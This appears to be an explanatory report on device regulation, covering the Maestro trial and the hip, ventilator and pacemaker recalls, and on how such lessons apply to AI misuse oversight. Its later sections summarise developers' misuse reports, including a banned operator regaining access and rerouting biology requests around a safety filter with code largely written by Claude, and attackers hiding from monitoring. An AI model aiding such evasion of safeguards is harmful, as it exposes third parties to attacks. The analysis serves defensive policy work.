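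### The Maestro trial

The Maestro Rechargeable System, made by EnteroMedics, is an implant for treating obesity. A surgeon places a pulse generator under the skin of the chest and runs two leads to the vagus nerve, which carries signals between the stomach and the brain. Electrical pulses block some of those signals, with the aim of making the patient feel full sooner.

An earlier version had failed in a trial of 294 people. According to FDA's summary of the evidence, which Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM* reproduces, patients with the active device lost 12.1 percent of their excess weight (weight above a healthy level) in a year, and the control group lost 12.0 percent. EnteroMedics suggested that patients had not worn the external power coil for long enough each day. The new version had a rechargeable battery inside the body.

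The company tested it on 239 people at eight sites in the United States and two in Australia, in a trial called ReCharge. The trial assigned 162 of them to the real device and 77 to a sham procedure. In its briefing paper for an advisory panel, FDA (2014) explains that surgeons gave the control group an anaesthetic, a similar number of incisions and a generator that did not work. Everyone received counselling on diet and exercise. The company had fixed its targets for the first 12 months in advance:

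| Target | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients lose at least 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group | 8.5 points more (24.4 against 15.9 percent) | No |
| At least 55 percent of treated patients lose 20 percent or more of their excess weight | 52.5 percent did | No |
| At least 45 percent of treated patients lose 25 percent or more | 38.3 percent did | No |
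| Fewer than 15 percent of treated patients have a serious adverse event from the device, its implantation or the therapy | 3.7 percent did | Yes |

Maestro missed the first target by a wider margin than the table shows. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 3.1 to 13.9 points, and success required the whole interval to lie above 10. With an interval of the same width, the observed difference would have had to exceed 15.4 points. But the interval excluded zero, so the device very probably had some effect.

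The Hospitalist's *FDA panel votes favorably on implanted nerve-blocking device for obesity* reports an example that an FDA reviewer gave the panel. A woman who was 5 feet 3 inches tall and weighed 225 pounds, 84 of them excess, would lose about 20 pounds with the device. On the trial's averages, she would have lost about 13 pounds with the sham procedure, so the device accounts for about 7 pounds. Blood pressure, cholesterol and similar measures improved slightly in both groups, with no statistically significant difference between them.

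EnteroMedics also submitted results at 18 months, when the gap had grown to 13.5 points. But by then 28 percent of the treated group and 45 percent of the control group were missing from the data, and most of the control group had learned that their device was a dummy. The larger gap would still have failed the original test, because the lower end of its confidence interval was 5.7 points.

The blinding was already weak at 12 months. Three-quarters of treated patients correctly guessed they had the working device, while only 15 percent of the control group still thought they had one. People who believe an implant is working may try harder with their diet, which could explain part of the 8.5 points.

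### The harms

Six serious adverse events counted towards the safety target, including two generator malfunctions. Nine patients had serious complications from the surgery, which EnteroMedics argued should not count. When FDA included these complications, the rate rose to 8.6 percent, or 14 of the 162 patients. The upper end of the confidence interval was 14.1 percent, just below the limit of 15 percent.

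Most of the surgical complications were fairly mild, such as nausea that kept a patient in hospital overnight. One patient bled from the liver and needed a transfusion. After the 12-month point, another patient chose to have the device removed and went home with an undetected hole in her stomach. She returned the next day very ill, and surgeons repaired the hole. Nobody died. Pain at the generator site was common in both groups, while heartburn affected about a quarter of treated patients and 4 percent of the control group. Patients with the implant also cannot have an MRI scan, so some may need another operation to remove it.

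### Three votes and a survey

The advisory panel met in June 2014 and voted 8 to 1 that there was reasonable assurance the device was safe, but 5 to 4 that there was not reasonable assurance it was effective. The panel then voted 6 to 2, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks.

A panel member could agree with both the second and third votes, although they look inconsistent. The Hospitalist quotes the gastroenterologist Karen Woods, who thought that the device worked for some patients, that they needed something less invasive than existing surgery, and that approval was unlikely to do much harm. Gary Falk, also a gastroenterologist, voted no because the results came close to the standard without reaching it. His position protects the value of setting targets in advance, because if a company can miss all its effectiveness targets and still win approval, the next company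 has less reason to take its own seriously.

FDA approved Maestro on 14 January 2015, but for a narrower use than EnteroMedics had proposed. The company had proposed no upper limit on body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). FDA set one at 45, the top of the range the trial was designed to cover. As a condition of approval, FDA also required the company to follow at least 100 patients and collect more data, according to Science & Enterprise's *FDA Approves Nerve Pathway Device for Obesity*.

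In its announcement, FDA acknowledged that the trial had missed its original endpoint. According to Nutrition Insight's *FDA approves first of kind device to treat obesity*, the agency still approved the device because of the trial results, the panel's advice, and a patient survey. The panel advised, among other things, that the 18-month data supported lasting weight loss, and a group of patients in the survey said they would accept the risks of such an implant for the weight loss expected. US law requires FDA to publish a summary of the evidence for and against a device it approves in this way, so outsiders can check the reasoning against the missed targets.

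FDA itself had sponsored the survey. In *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (2015), Ho and colleagues describe how 540 American adults with a BMI of at least 30 weighed the effectiveness, safety and other features of weight-loss devices. The survey was a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways at once, such as one with more weight loss and another with a lower risk of death. From these choices, researchers can work out how much of one thing people will give up for another. The team turned the answers into a spreadsheet tool that, as *Patients at the center of regulatory decisions* explains, calculates the benefit needed to offset a device's risks.

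In Ho and colleagues' example, a risk-tolerant patient facing a 0.01 percent chance of death would want to lose about 10 percent of total body weight and keep it off for five years. For the 225-pound woman, that is about 22.5 pounds. Maestro patients came close, losing an average of 20 pounds, but the evidence covered 18 months at most, and the device accounted for only about 7 of those pounds.

The trials could not confirm so low a risk of death either. None of the about 480 people who received the full implant across three studies died, but a sample that size can only rule out a risk above about 0.6 percent, some 60 times the figure in the example. So the survey gives Maestro weaker support than FDA's announcement implies. RTI International, which ran the survey with FDA, acknowledges in *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* that nobody can say how much weight the agency gave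 it. Such surveys have also remained rare. By 2020, according to *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process*, patient-preference data had figured in only five completed decisions on marketing a device.

The benefit was small and uncertain, but the approval was still defensible because the known harms were mostly treatable and patients could decline the implant. Possible victims of AI misuse would find it much harder to refuse the risk.

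### A model with no single intended use

FDA reviewers consider every factor in the context of a device's intended use. For Maestro, this was weight reduction in adults within a certain BMI range for whom a supervised weight-loss programme had failed. This definition determined who joined the trial, which benefits counted and which alternatives were relevant. Nobody can define the intended use of a general-purpose AI model so narrowly, because the same model drafts letters, repairs software and answers questions about viruses, and its developer discovers many of its uses only after release.

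If a developer declared a very broad intended use, such as lawful help with any intellectual task, no trial could measure its benefit, and a single total would hide the uses that bring little benefit and a lot of risk. Help with advanced virology might be valuable to a few thousand scientists and dangerous if misused, yet it would pass easily if the developer also counted the value of helping everybody with emails and homework.

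Judging the risky uses separately makes more sense. The developer would weigh the benefits of virology help against its risks, and could then restrict it to vetted laboratories, as FDA restricted Maestro to patients like those in the trial. A restriction on a model is easier to get around, though, because a person with a working jailbreak needs nobody's agreement, whereas a patient has to persuade a surgeon to implant a Maestro.

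ISO 14971 was written for medical devices, but it is also useful for assessing AI misuse. Under the standard, reasonably foreseeable misuse can be intentional, so a developer cannot dismiss malicious users as outside the intended use. The standard's order of risk controls also applies fairly well to AI models. Removing dangerous material from the training data resembles safe design, and monitoring resembles a protective measure. Information for users is the weakest control for a device, and it does almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse of a model. A warning helps people who want to avoid harm, but a warning about dangerous capabilities may attract someone planning an attack.

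Estimating the probability of misuse is harder than estimating the probability of accidents, such as a nurse's typing error, because attackers change their methods to get around safeguards. Device regulators faced the same problem when security researchers showed that an attacker could tamper with pacemakers.

The official guidance offers developers little help. ISO/TS 24971-2, published in 2026, covers how to apply ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning, but it excludes large language models, which underlie today's general-purpose AI systems.

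### Benefits for users, harm to strangers

Each Maestro patient took the risk of surgery and got whatever weight loss followed. When a developer releases an AI model, its users get most of the benefit, but misuse can harm other people.

Adding up benefits and harms then gives disturbing results. Suppose that 100 million people use a model and each values it at £10 a year, for a total benefit of £1 billion. At HSE's current figure for a fatal injury, that would offset about 440 deaths a year. If the model doubled its users without attracting more criminals, the benefit would offset twice as many deaths. FDA avoids the crudest version of this calculation because US law requires it to weigh benefits to health, so EnteroMedics' profits did not count in Maestro's favour.

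Developers can fairly reply that the two groups overlap. Many users are also potential victims, and nonusers gain when a model helps someone find a new drug or repair a flaw in widely used software. Medicine has this problem too, since prescription painkillers have harmed people other than the intended patients. But the overlap is uneven, and a large total benefit does not make up for the harm to those who gain little. A small hospital that cannot afford AI-assisted security may get little from the model and still lose its records to an attacker who used it.

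### What could replace the patient survey

The obvious substitute is to survey the general public using Ho and colleagues' method, asking people to choose between imaginary AI releases with different benefits and different chances of a serious attack. A regulator could use the answers to estimate how the public weighs those benefits against the risk. The answers would probably be less reliable than those about weight loss, because few people have an intuitive sense of a 1 in 100,000 chance of an epidemic, and nobody could tell them the true figure for a particular model.

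Even a perfect survey would not amount to consent from everyone a model puts at risk. FDA could approve Maestro for the patients willing to take the risk without affecting anyone else. A developer can't limit a model's risk to the people who accept it, so if 70 percent of the public accepted the danger, the other 30 percent would still be exposed.

A public authority could instead limit the risk to third parties, and a developer could use benefits to justify risk only below that limit. HSE's upper limits and its Canvey Island criterion already work roughly this way. Residents near the Canvey refineries did not consent individually, but they could vote out the ministers who had judged the risk tolerable. That is weaker than a patient's signed consent but much better than a decision by the company alone. It works less well across borders, since a model released in California can help somebody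 attack a hospital in Kenya, and Kenyan citizens have no vote in California.

Advisory panels could help apply such a limit. An AI panel could include people from hospitals, banks and public health agencies, which would have to deal with the damage. FDA's practice of taking separate votes would be worth copying, because a single vote on Maestro would have hidden the majority's doubt that the device worked. Members could vote first on whether the safeguards were effective and then on whether the release was justified, and publish their reasons.

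Making developers pay for the harm would also make them take the victims' losses into account. This might work for ordinary fraud or a ransomware attack, if investigators could show that the model had contributed. It would be much less effective for an engineered epidemic, because the damages could exceed the value of everything the company owned.

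## Surveillance after sale: the DePuy hip and the Philips breathing machines

A clinical trial can miss harms that matter once thousands of people use a device. In the ReCharge trial, 162 people received a working Maestro. If a complication affects one patient in 1,000, there is about an 85 percent chance that none of them would have had it. This is why regulators require post-market surveillance. AI developers rely on the same idea when they promise to tighten a model's safeguards if people misuse it. That promise is a good reason to accept a risk only if evidence of harm arrives in time and someone is required to respond to it.

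### What manufacturers must report

In the United States, a manufacturer must report to FDA when it learns of an event that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. As FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* explains, it must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause such harm. Doctors and patients may report problems voluntarily. The EU's Medical Device Regulation imposes similar duties with different deadlines:

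| Duty | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious events | Within 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health |
| Review all the evidence periodically | Usually yearly, for devices that went through full approval | A safety report at least yearly for higher-risk devices and every two years for medium-risk ones |
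| Study patients after sale | When FDA orders it, at approval or later | Part of every manufacturer's plan, unless it can justify leaving it out |
| Correct or recall a dangerous device | The manufacturer tells FDA within 10 working days of starting, and FDA can order a recall | The manufacturer tells the authorities beforehand unless the matter is urgent, and they can order a withdrawal |

European manufacturers must also report a significant rise in minor incidents if it could change the benefit-risk judgment.

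Surveillance after sale depends largely on how the manufacturer interprets the complaints it receives. An engineer who finds a worn part in a returned machine has to decide whether the same fault could seriously hurt somebody. If the company decides it could not, FDA may never hear about the fault.

### How the ASR hip reached patients

DePuy Orthopaedics, part of Johnson & Johnson, made two artificial hips under the name ASR (articular surface replacement). One, a resurfacing hip, capped the top of the thigh bone instead of removing it. The other, the ASR XL, was a conventional total replacement. In both, a metal ball moved against a metal socket.

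FDA cleared a version of the ASR XL in July 2008 without a trial like Maestro's. DePuy used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. According to Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, this means only that FDA considers the device no less safe and no less effective than the earlier one. The earlier device may have been cleared the same way, in a chain going back to products sold before device regulation began in 1976. Many of those products had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness. A manufacturer could even cite a device that its maker had voluntarily recalled. Ardaugh and colleagues counted 95 different devices in the hip's ancestry.

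When each device is compared only with the one before it, a large increase in the failure rate can go unnoticed. If reviewers cannot detect a 5 percent increase from one device to the next, the rate could be 63 percent higher after ten such steps, even though every comparison looked fine. Assessing marginal risk has the same weakness when a developer compares each model with its predecessor.

Other approval routes had gaps too. The cardiologist Rita Redberg told UCSF (2013) that the FDA's stricter approval process does not always involve randomised trials. Graves (2011) points out in *What is happening with hip replacement?* that a new hip in Australia did not need clinical evidence of its own. The country's orthopaedic association had asked for stricter rules some years before.

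### Four years from warning to recall

Australia did have a very good registry, in which the orthopaedic association recorded hip replacements and any later operations to revise them. DePuy introduced the resurfacing hip there in 2003 and the XL in 2004. The registry published its first concerns about the resurfacing hip in 2006. In 2007 it classed the hip as an outlier, meaning its revision rate was more than twice that of all other resurfacing hips combined, a statistically significant difference. It classed both versions as outliers in 2008 and 2009.

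DePuy withdrew both hips from Australia in December 2009, when more than 5,500 Australians had received one. HSA's *Recall of medical devices*, a notice from Singapore's health regulator, records that DePuy warned health professionals in March 2010 that more patients than expected were needing revision surgery. The company recalled the hips worldwide in late August 2010, after the registry for England and Wales supplied further evidence. By then about 93,000 people had received one.

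Healio (2010) reported the figures for England and Wales at the time of the recall. For Australia, dangerousdrugs.us (2013) and *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* quote five-year rates from an analysis by de Steiger and colleagues, and Graves gives later rates.

| Share of patients needing revision | ASR resurfacing hip | ASR XL |
|---|---|---|
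| Australia, within 5 years | 10.9% (4% for other resurfacing hips) | 9.3% (3.4% for other conventional hips) |
| Australia, within 6 years | 11.1% | 13.6% |
| England and Wales, within 5 years | About 12% | About 13% |

Even these figures may understate the harm. *Framing the failure of medical implants*, a study of British media coverage, notes that blood tests could suggest that a resurfaced hip was failing before the patient felt any pain.

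DePuy could have argued in 2006 that there was little evidence, and that surgeons might have been putting the socket in at a poor angle. It sent doctors a brochure about positioning the socket, according to *DePuy ASR timeline*, a chronology from an American law firm that represents patients. The argument was much weaker by 2007, because the registry's test for an outlier already allowed for chance. But failing that test did not automatically trigger any action. Surgeons could stop using the hip, and Graves says the early warnings significantly reduced its use in Australia. DePuy kept selling it elsewhere for almost three more years.

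A developer could avoid this weakness by deciding before release what evidence of misuse would make it restrict a model, and who could enforce that decision if the company hesitated.

### Why complaints cannot give a failure rate

FDA was receiving complaints about the ASR as well. The law firm's chronology counts 239 in 2008 and 424 in 2009. The increase looks alarming, but the number of complaints depends on three things:

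complaints = hips in use × share that fail × share of failures that somebody reports.

To calculate the hip's failure rate from the 424 complaints, FDA would have needed to know how many hips were in use and roughly how many failures went unreported. If 10,000 hips were in use and people reported half of all failures, 424 complaints would mean 848 failures, a terrible rate of 8.5 percent. If 40,000 hips were in use and people reported 90 percent of failures, the same number of complaints would mean about 471 failures, an excellent rate of 1.2 percent.

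The Australian registry recorded both how many ASR XL hips surgeons had implanted (4,406) and which of them had needed revision. If every patient had reached the five-year mark, a 9.3 percent rate would mean about 410 revisions, compared with about 150 at the rate for other conventional hips. Chance would rarely move the lower figure by more than 25. Many patients had received their hips less than five years earlier, so the registry's statisticians had to estimate the rate from how long each patient had been observed, but the comparison works the same way.

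A registry can also reveal a problem fairly early. Among only 500 patients followed for five years, the same rates would produce about 47 revisions instead of 17, far too large a difference to attribute to chance.

### The Philips machines

Philips Respironics sold ventilators and machines that treat sleep apnoea by blowing air through a mask. Foam inside them reduced noise and vibration. The foam could break down, and users might then inhale or swallow black particles, or breathe in invisible chemicals.

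From 2011 to April 2021, Philips sent FDA only 30 reports it linked to the foam, eight of them from the United States. None mentioned an injury or death. In April 2021 the company told FDA it intended to act, and in June it began a recall that affected 15 million devices worldwide. In July FDA classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category.

Philips had known for years that the foam might be a problem. FDA inspected one of its factories between August and November 2021, and the investigator listed at least 14 tests and assessments, the earliest from April 2016, in which the company had noted concerns about the foam. FDA cautions that an investigator's list is not a final finding that a company broke the rules. In 2023 reporters from ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that Philips had held back more than 3,700 complaints over 11 years. Philips replied that it had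 evaluated complaints case by case.

Once the public knew about the foam, the number of reports exploded:

| Period | Reports to FDA | Deaths in those reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 to April 2021 | 30 | 0 |
| April 2021 to April 2022 | More than 21,000 | 130 |
| May to July 2022 | More than 48,000 | 57 |
| August to October 2022 | More than 21,000 | 106 |
| November and December 2022 | More than 8,000 | 81 |
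| January to June 2023 | More than 10,000 | 76 |
| July to September 2023 | More than 7,000 | 111 |

The rise in reports was at least partly due to publicity, since the foam did not become thousands of times more dangerous in 2021. Philips' *Respironics FAQs* says that complaints rose steeply after the company's public statements. In March 2022 FDA also ordered Philips to notify users, because its earlier efforts had been inadequate, and the three months with the most reports came soon afterwards.

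The 561 reported deaths also don't show that the foam killed 561 people. If 1 percent of 15 million users died each year from all causes, that would be 150,000 deaths a year with or without faulty foam. The foam might have caused none of the reported deaths, or many deaths that nobody reported. The FDA warns that such reports usually cannot establish how often an event happens or what caused it.

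The recall was slow and had dangers of its own. FDA worried about patients who could not safely stop using a machine before a replacement arrived, and it kept some types of machine on its shortage list until 2023. MassDevice reported that Philips was still effectively out of the market nearly three years after the recall began. In April 2024 a court restricted the company's production and sales and required it to carry out an agreed plan for replacements and refunds.

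Unless a model's weights are open, its developer can act much faster than this by changing a filter for every user at once. But that speed only helps if the developer knows something is wrong.

### What an AI developer can see

A developer can keep a record of what each customer asked and how the model answered. DePuy had no comparable record for its hips. But the developer's record usually ends before any harm begins. A criminal who uses a model to help write malicious software runs it later on someone else's computer, and the victim has no idea which model was used. A patient with a failing hip, by contrast, goes back to a surgeon, who can look up the brand.

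Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, describes misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological research and conventional weapons, as well as distillation, in which another lab trains its own model on Claude's answers.

In some cases Anthropic could see much of the harm. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them over two weeks. Anthropic could count the messages, about 2.36 million, but each exchange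 looked like ordinary role-play and gave no sign of the fraud.

A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, which monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, but the platform kept running because it used other models on local computers. Closing an account ends access to Claude but, unlike a recall, doesn't try to remove the dangerous product from use.

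The five biology cases are harder to interpret because they involved working scientists whose research might produce either medicines or weapons, and Anthropic does not claim any of them intended harm. In one case, its safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator regained access within days. The operator later changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, using code that Claude largely wrote.

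### Misuse that nobody noticed

Anthropic describes the cases in its report as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical ones. Like FDA's complaints, they therefore lack a denominator, because the report gives neither a total for attempted misuse nor an estimate of the share its investigators missed. A rise in such cases from one report to the next could mean more misuse, better detection or a different choice of what to publish.

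Anthropic did search more systematically once. It examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had dangerous uses. This search is closer to a registry, but it counts only activity that Anthropic could connect to those institutions.

Anthropic's monitoring has large blind spots. Some customers use a service that keeps no record of their conversations, and the chikungunya platform used one to hide its traffic. Other people reach Claude through resellers that mix many users together, or with keys stolen from legitimate customers, so their requests appear to come from somebody else. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one distillation case. This may mean that the safeguards on those models work well, that attackers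 found weaker models sufficient, or that attackers hid successfully.

In Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who directs the organisation's biological policy work, is more reassured. He finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts, and he considers the risks manageable. He is right that the report is valuable evidence of attempted misuse. But it includes only the misuse Anthropic detected, so it would look much the same whether Anthropic caught 90 percent of serious attempts or 10 percent.

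A developer could estimate the difference by hiring testers to misuse the model secretly and measuring how many attempts its investigators catch. If they caught 30 of 100 planted attempts, 60 detected cases of real misuse would suggest about 200 in total, as long as real attackers were no better at hiding than the testers.

The developer could also estimate how many cases it misses by comparing independent sources of detection. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds cases through its own tools and enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Suppose its tools find 40 cases, its partners find 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The tools caught two-thirds of the partners' cases. If they catch two-thirds of all cases, the total is about 60, of which about ten are on neither list. Careful attackers probably evade both the tools and the partners, which would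 make this estimate too low.

### What OpenAI and Google add

OpenAI publishes similar collections of cases. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages. Each developer may then see only a part of the operation that looks harmless.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, with a section on the impact of each. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russians had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Local employees who did not know whom they were working for appeared to have produced much of what it published. ChatGPT helped the operation, but it would be very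 difficult to estimate how much less damage the Russians would have done without it.

Google has a better view of the victims because its security business, Mandiant, investigates break-ins. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on those investigations and on activity in Gemini, Google's own model. Google has also reported finding an attacker who had an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw and planned to use it widely. Google believes AI helped develop the exploit and thinks it may have prevented the attack. Its later reports, in September and November, also cover other companies' AI tools, and the group now describes attackers using groups of autonomous AI agents.

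Newer laws require developers to report some serious incidents, but developers cannot report harm they never learn about. Investigators who start from the victim can find misuse that left no trace in a developer's logs. A registry of serious cyberattacks could build on this work by recording every known attack in some category, such as break-ins at hospitals, and noting any evidence that the attackers used AI. It would still miss attacks that nobody discovered, and investigators would often be unsure what role AI played. But researchers could use it to calculate rates, which they cannot do from a company's selected cases.

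### When waiting for a signal works

Surveillance suits harms that are frequent and limited. The ASR's failures were painful, and some patients never fully recovered, but a few dozen extra revisions were enough to show that something was wrong. Faster action could then have protected most of the people who later received the hip. Fraud and routine cyberattacks are similar. A developer that finds criminals using its model every week can change a safeguard and see whether the detected cases fall, although it also has to check that the criminals haven't learned to avoid detection.

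A rare catastrophe gives no such opportunity. The invented model adds 0.2 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.01 with safeguards that work. The chance of a year without an attack is 99 percent if the safeguards work and still 82 percent if they do nothing. The developer would need about 15 years without an attack to rule out useless safeguards with 95 percent confidence, and it would have replaced the model long before then. The first clear signal might be an attack that kills thousands of people.

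The developer can watch for earlier signs instead. Its logs can help it estimate how many people seek dangerous help and how often the safeguards stop them, two of the inputs to the residual risk calculation. The logs are much less useful for estimating how far the model's help would raise anyone's chance of success, or how many people an attack would kill. Those estimates have to come from testing and expert judgment before release.

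A developer could still agree in advance to restrict biology help if, for example, more than a set share of dangerous requests got past its filters. It would need to keep measuring its detection rate with planted attempts. Otherwise, it could mistake better detection for a surge in misuse, or be reassured by a fall in cases when attackers had moved to a service that keeps no logs.

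## The pacemaker firmware update: device regulation meets a deliberate attacker

In 2017, the FDA had to decide what to do about security weaknesses in 465,000 pacemakers. Even a perfect registry could not have measured the risk that somebody would hack one, because there were no known attacks to record.

### A warning from a short seller

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. Many pacemakers communicate by radio, so doctors can check and adjust them without surgery. In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, published a report on security weaknesses in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. According to Citeline's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*, Muddy Waters did the research with MedSec, a security company. The Washington Times (2017) reports that St. Jude disputed the claims and sued for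 defamation. Abbott, which bought St. Jude soon afterwards, later settled the case.

Muddy Waters stood to profit from the bad news, so suspicion was fair, but FDA confirmed that the pacemakers had weaknesses that could let an intruder run down the battery or make the device pace the heart wrongly. On 23 August 2017 FDA approved new firmware, the software embedded in the device, to fix these weaknesses. The agency classed the update as a recall, although it and Abbott advised against removing any pacemakers. According to an outside expert cited in Nextgov/FCW's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017), it was the first recall of this kind to affect implanted devices.

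In *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, judged that an attacker would need to be highly skilled and close to the patient. Researchers had publicly demonstrated the weaknesses, but nobody had published ready-made code for exploiting them.

### The patient's choice

Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. Meanwhile the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at a fixed 67 beats a minute. FDA's notice, which CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduces, gives the malfunction rates from St. Jude's earlier firmware updates. Multiplying them by 465,000 shows what to expect if every American patient had the update:

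| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected cases among 465,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| The update is incomplete and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | About 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

There was no comparable figure for the risk of not updating the pacemaker, but we can work out how large that risk would have to be to justify the update. Suppose that a complete failure during the update is as bad as a successful attack, that the lesser malfunctions do no lasting harm, and that the new firmware stops every attack. Updating everybody is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than 14 attacks over the remaining life of the devices. For a single patient, the break-even chance of an attack is about 1 in 33,000.

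The true break-even point is probably lower, since a pacemaker that fails in a clinic does so with a doctor present, whereas the victim of an attack might be alone. It also varies between patients. A failed update is more dangerous for someone whose heart cannot manage without the pacemaker, and a successful one is less useful if the device is nearly due for replacement. A prominent politician might reasonably worry more about an attack than a retired teacher.

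The FDA left the decision to doctors and patients. It told doctors to consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker, how old the device was and what the patient preferred. For the most dependent patients, it suggested doing the update where temporary pacing and a replacement generator were available. Zeitler and Kramer (2021), in *What Should Cardiac Patients Know About Device Cybersecurity Prior to Implantation?*, point out that patients differ in how much they need or want to know about cybersecurity risks. A doctor could give patients a percentage for the risk that the update would cause a malfunction, but could only describe the risk of an attack.

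Few patients had complications after the updates. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reported that doctors worldwide had updated about 406,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators in two years, and that about 130 patients (0.032 percent) had complications. Most of them felt discomfort from the backup pacing, and about 16 needed more surgery. For pacemakers alone, the complication rate was 0.050 percent. Only about a quarter of Abbott's active devices had received the update by then, though new ones came with the latest security software.

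FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists alerts going back to 2013, including those about St. Jude's devices, and the agency knows of no injury or death connected with any of them. This is only partly reassuring, because *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* warns that someone could have carried out such an attack stealthily, and a heart patient's sudden death does not usually lead to an investigation into hacking.

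### Exploitability in place of probability

A manufacturer following ISO 14971 would normally estimate the probability of harm, as in the morphine pump example. This is difficult for cyberattacks because attackers may ignore a weakness for ten years and then exploit it everywhere in a week. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its current guidance for companies seeking permission to sell a device, rejects the approach for cyberattacks on the grounds that neither past incidents nor modelling can provide a likelihood.

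One traditional approach is to assume that the attack will happen, setting its probability to one. FDA accepts this, but it makes every potentially fatal weakness look equally urgent, so a company with twenty of them cannot tell which to fix first. *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), FDA's guidance for devices already on sale, suggests instead rating exploitability, meaning how easily somebody could take advantage of the weakness.

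FDA's example of a rating tool is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry uses widely. An analyst records, among other things, whether an attacker has to be near the device, how complex the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account, whether working attack code exists and whether a fix is available. CISA scored the three pacemaker weaknesses 7.5, 5.3 and 3.1 out of 10. Those scores also include damage to the device and its data, but the manufacturer has to judge injury to the patient separately. For this, FDA suggests five severity levels, from negligible (temporary discomfort) through minor, serious and critical to catastrophic (death).

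The manufacturer can then plot each weakness on a matrix of exploitability against severity. A weakness that is hard to exploit and could cause only discomfort is "controlled", meaning the residual risk is acceptable. If it is easy to exploit and could kill, it is "uncontrolled", and the manufacturer has to act. Many weaknesses fall in between. FDA recognises that these are harder to judge but still wants each one classified as controlled or uncontrolled.

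FDA takes existing safeguards into account when judging whether a risk is controlled. In one of its examples, a manufacturer learns that a device has an unused communication port. The risk is controlled if another feature prevents anyone from installing rogue firmware remotely, and uncontrolled otherwise. In another example, which closely resembles the St. Jude case, a researcher finds that an unauthorised person could reprogram an implant such as a pacemaker. The flaw is only moderately exploitable and nobody has attacked a patient, but the risk is uncontrolled because an attack could be fatal.

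The rating determines what the manufacturer has to do next:

| | Controlled risk | Uncontrolled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | A routine update, which FDA encourages even though the risk is acceptable | As quickly as possible, with temporary protections in the meantime |
| Telling users | Information about the remaining risk and how to limit it | A description of the weakness, its possible effects and any protections |
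| Telling FDA | Usually no separate report, though makers of the highest-risk devices include it in their annual one | A report, unless the company qualifies for an exemption |

To qualify for the exemption, the company must know of no death or serious harm from the weakness. It must tell its customers and have a plan within 30 days of learning about the problem, and distribute a working fix within 60. It must also belong to an organisation through which companies share information about threats. A company that misses either deadline has to file a report. The arrangement is clever because it rewards speed and sharing in a field where companies might otherwise stay quiet. The deadlines are also demanding for an implant, given that about a year passed between the Muddy Waters report and the new pacemaker firmware.

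### What the matrix leaves out

FDA defines a controlled risk as one that is sufficiently low, and the manufacturer decides which risks on its own matrix meet that definition. The method therefore helps a company apply an acceptance criterion consistently but doesn't supply one.

It also omits motive. Exploitability helps to estimate how many attempts succeed, but not how many people try. Very few people want to kill a stranger through a pacemaker, which may explain the lack of known victims better than any safeguard does. Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, reviewed 18 FDA alerts issued between 2013 and 2025 and classed the weaknesses in 17 of them as high severity. A rating that is almost always the same is little help in setting priorities, and there were no known injuries in these cases.

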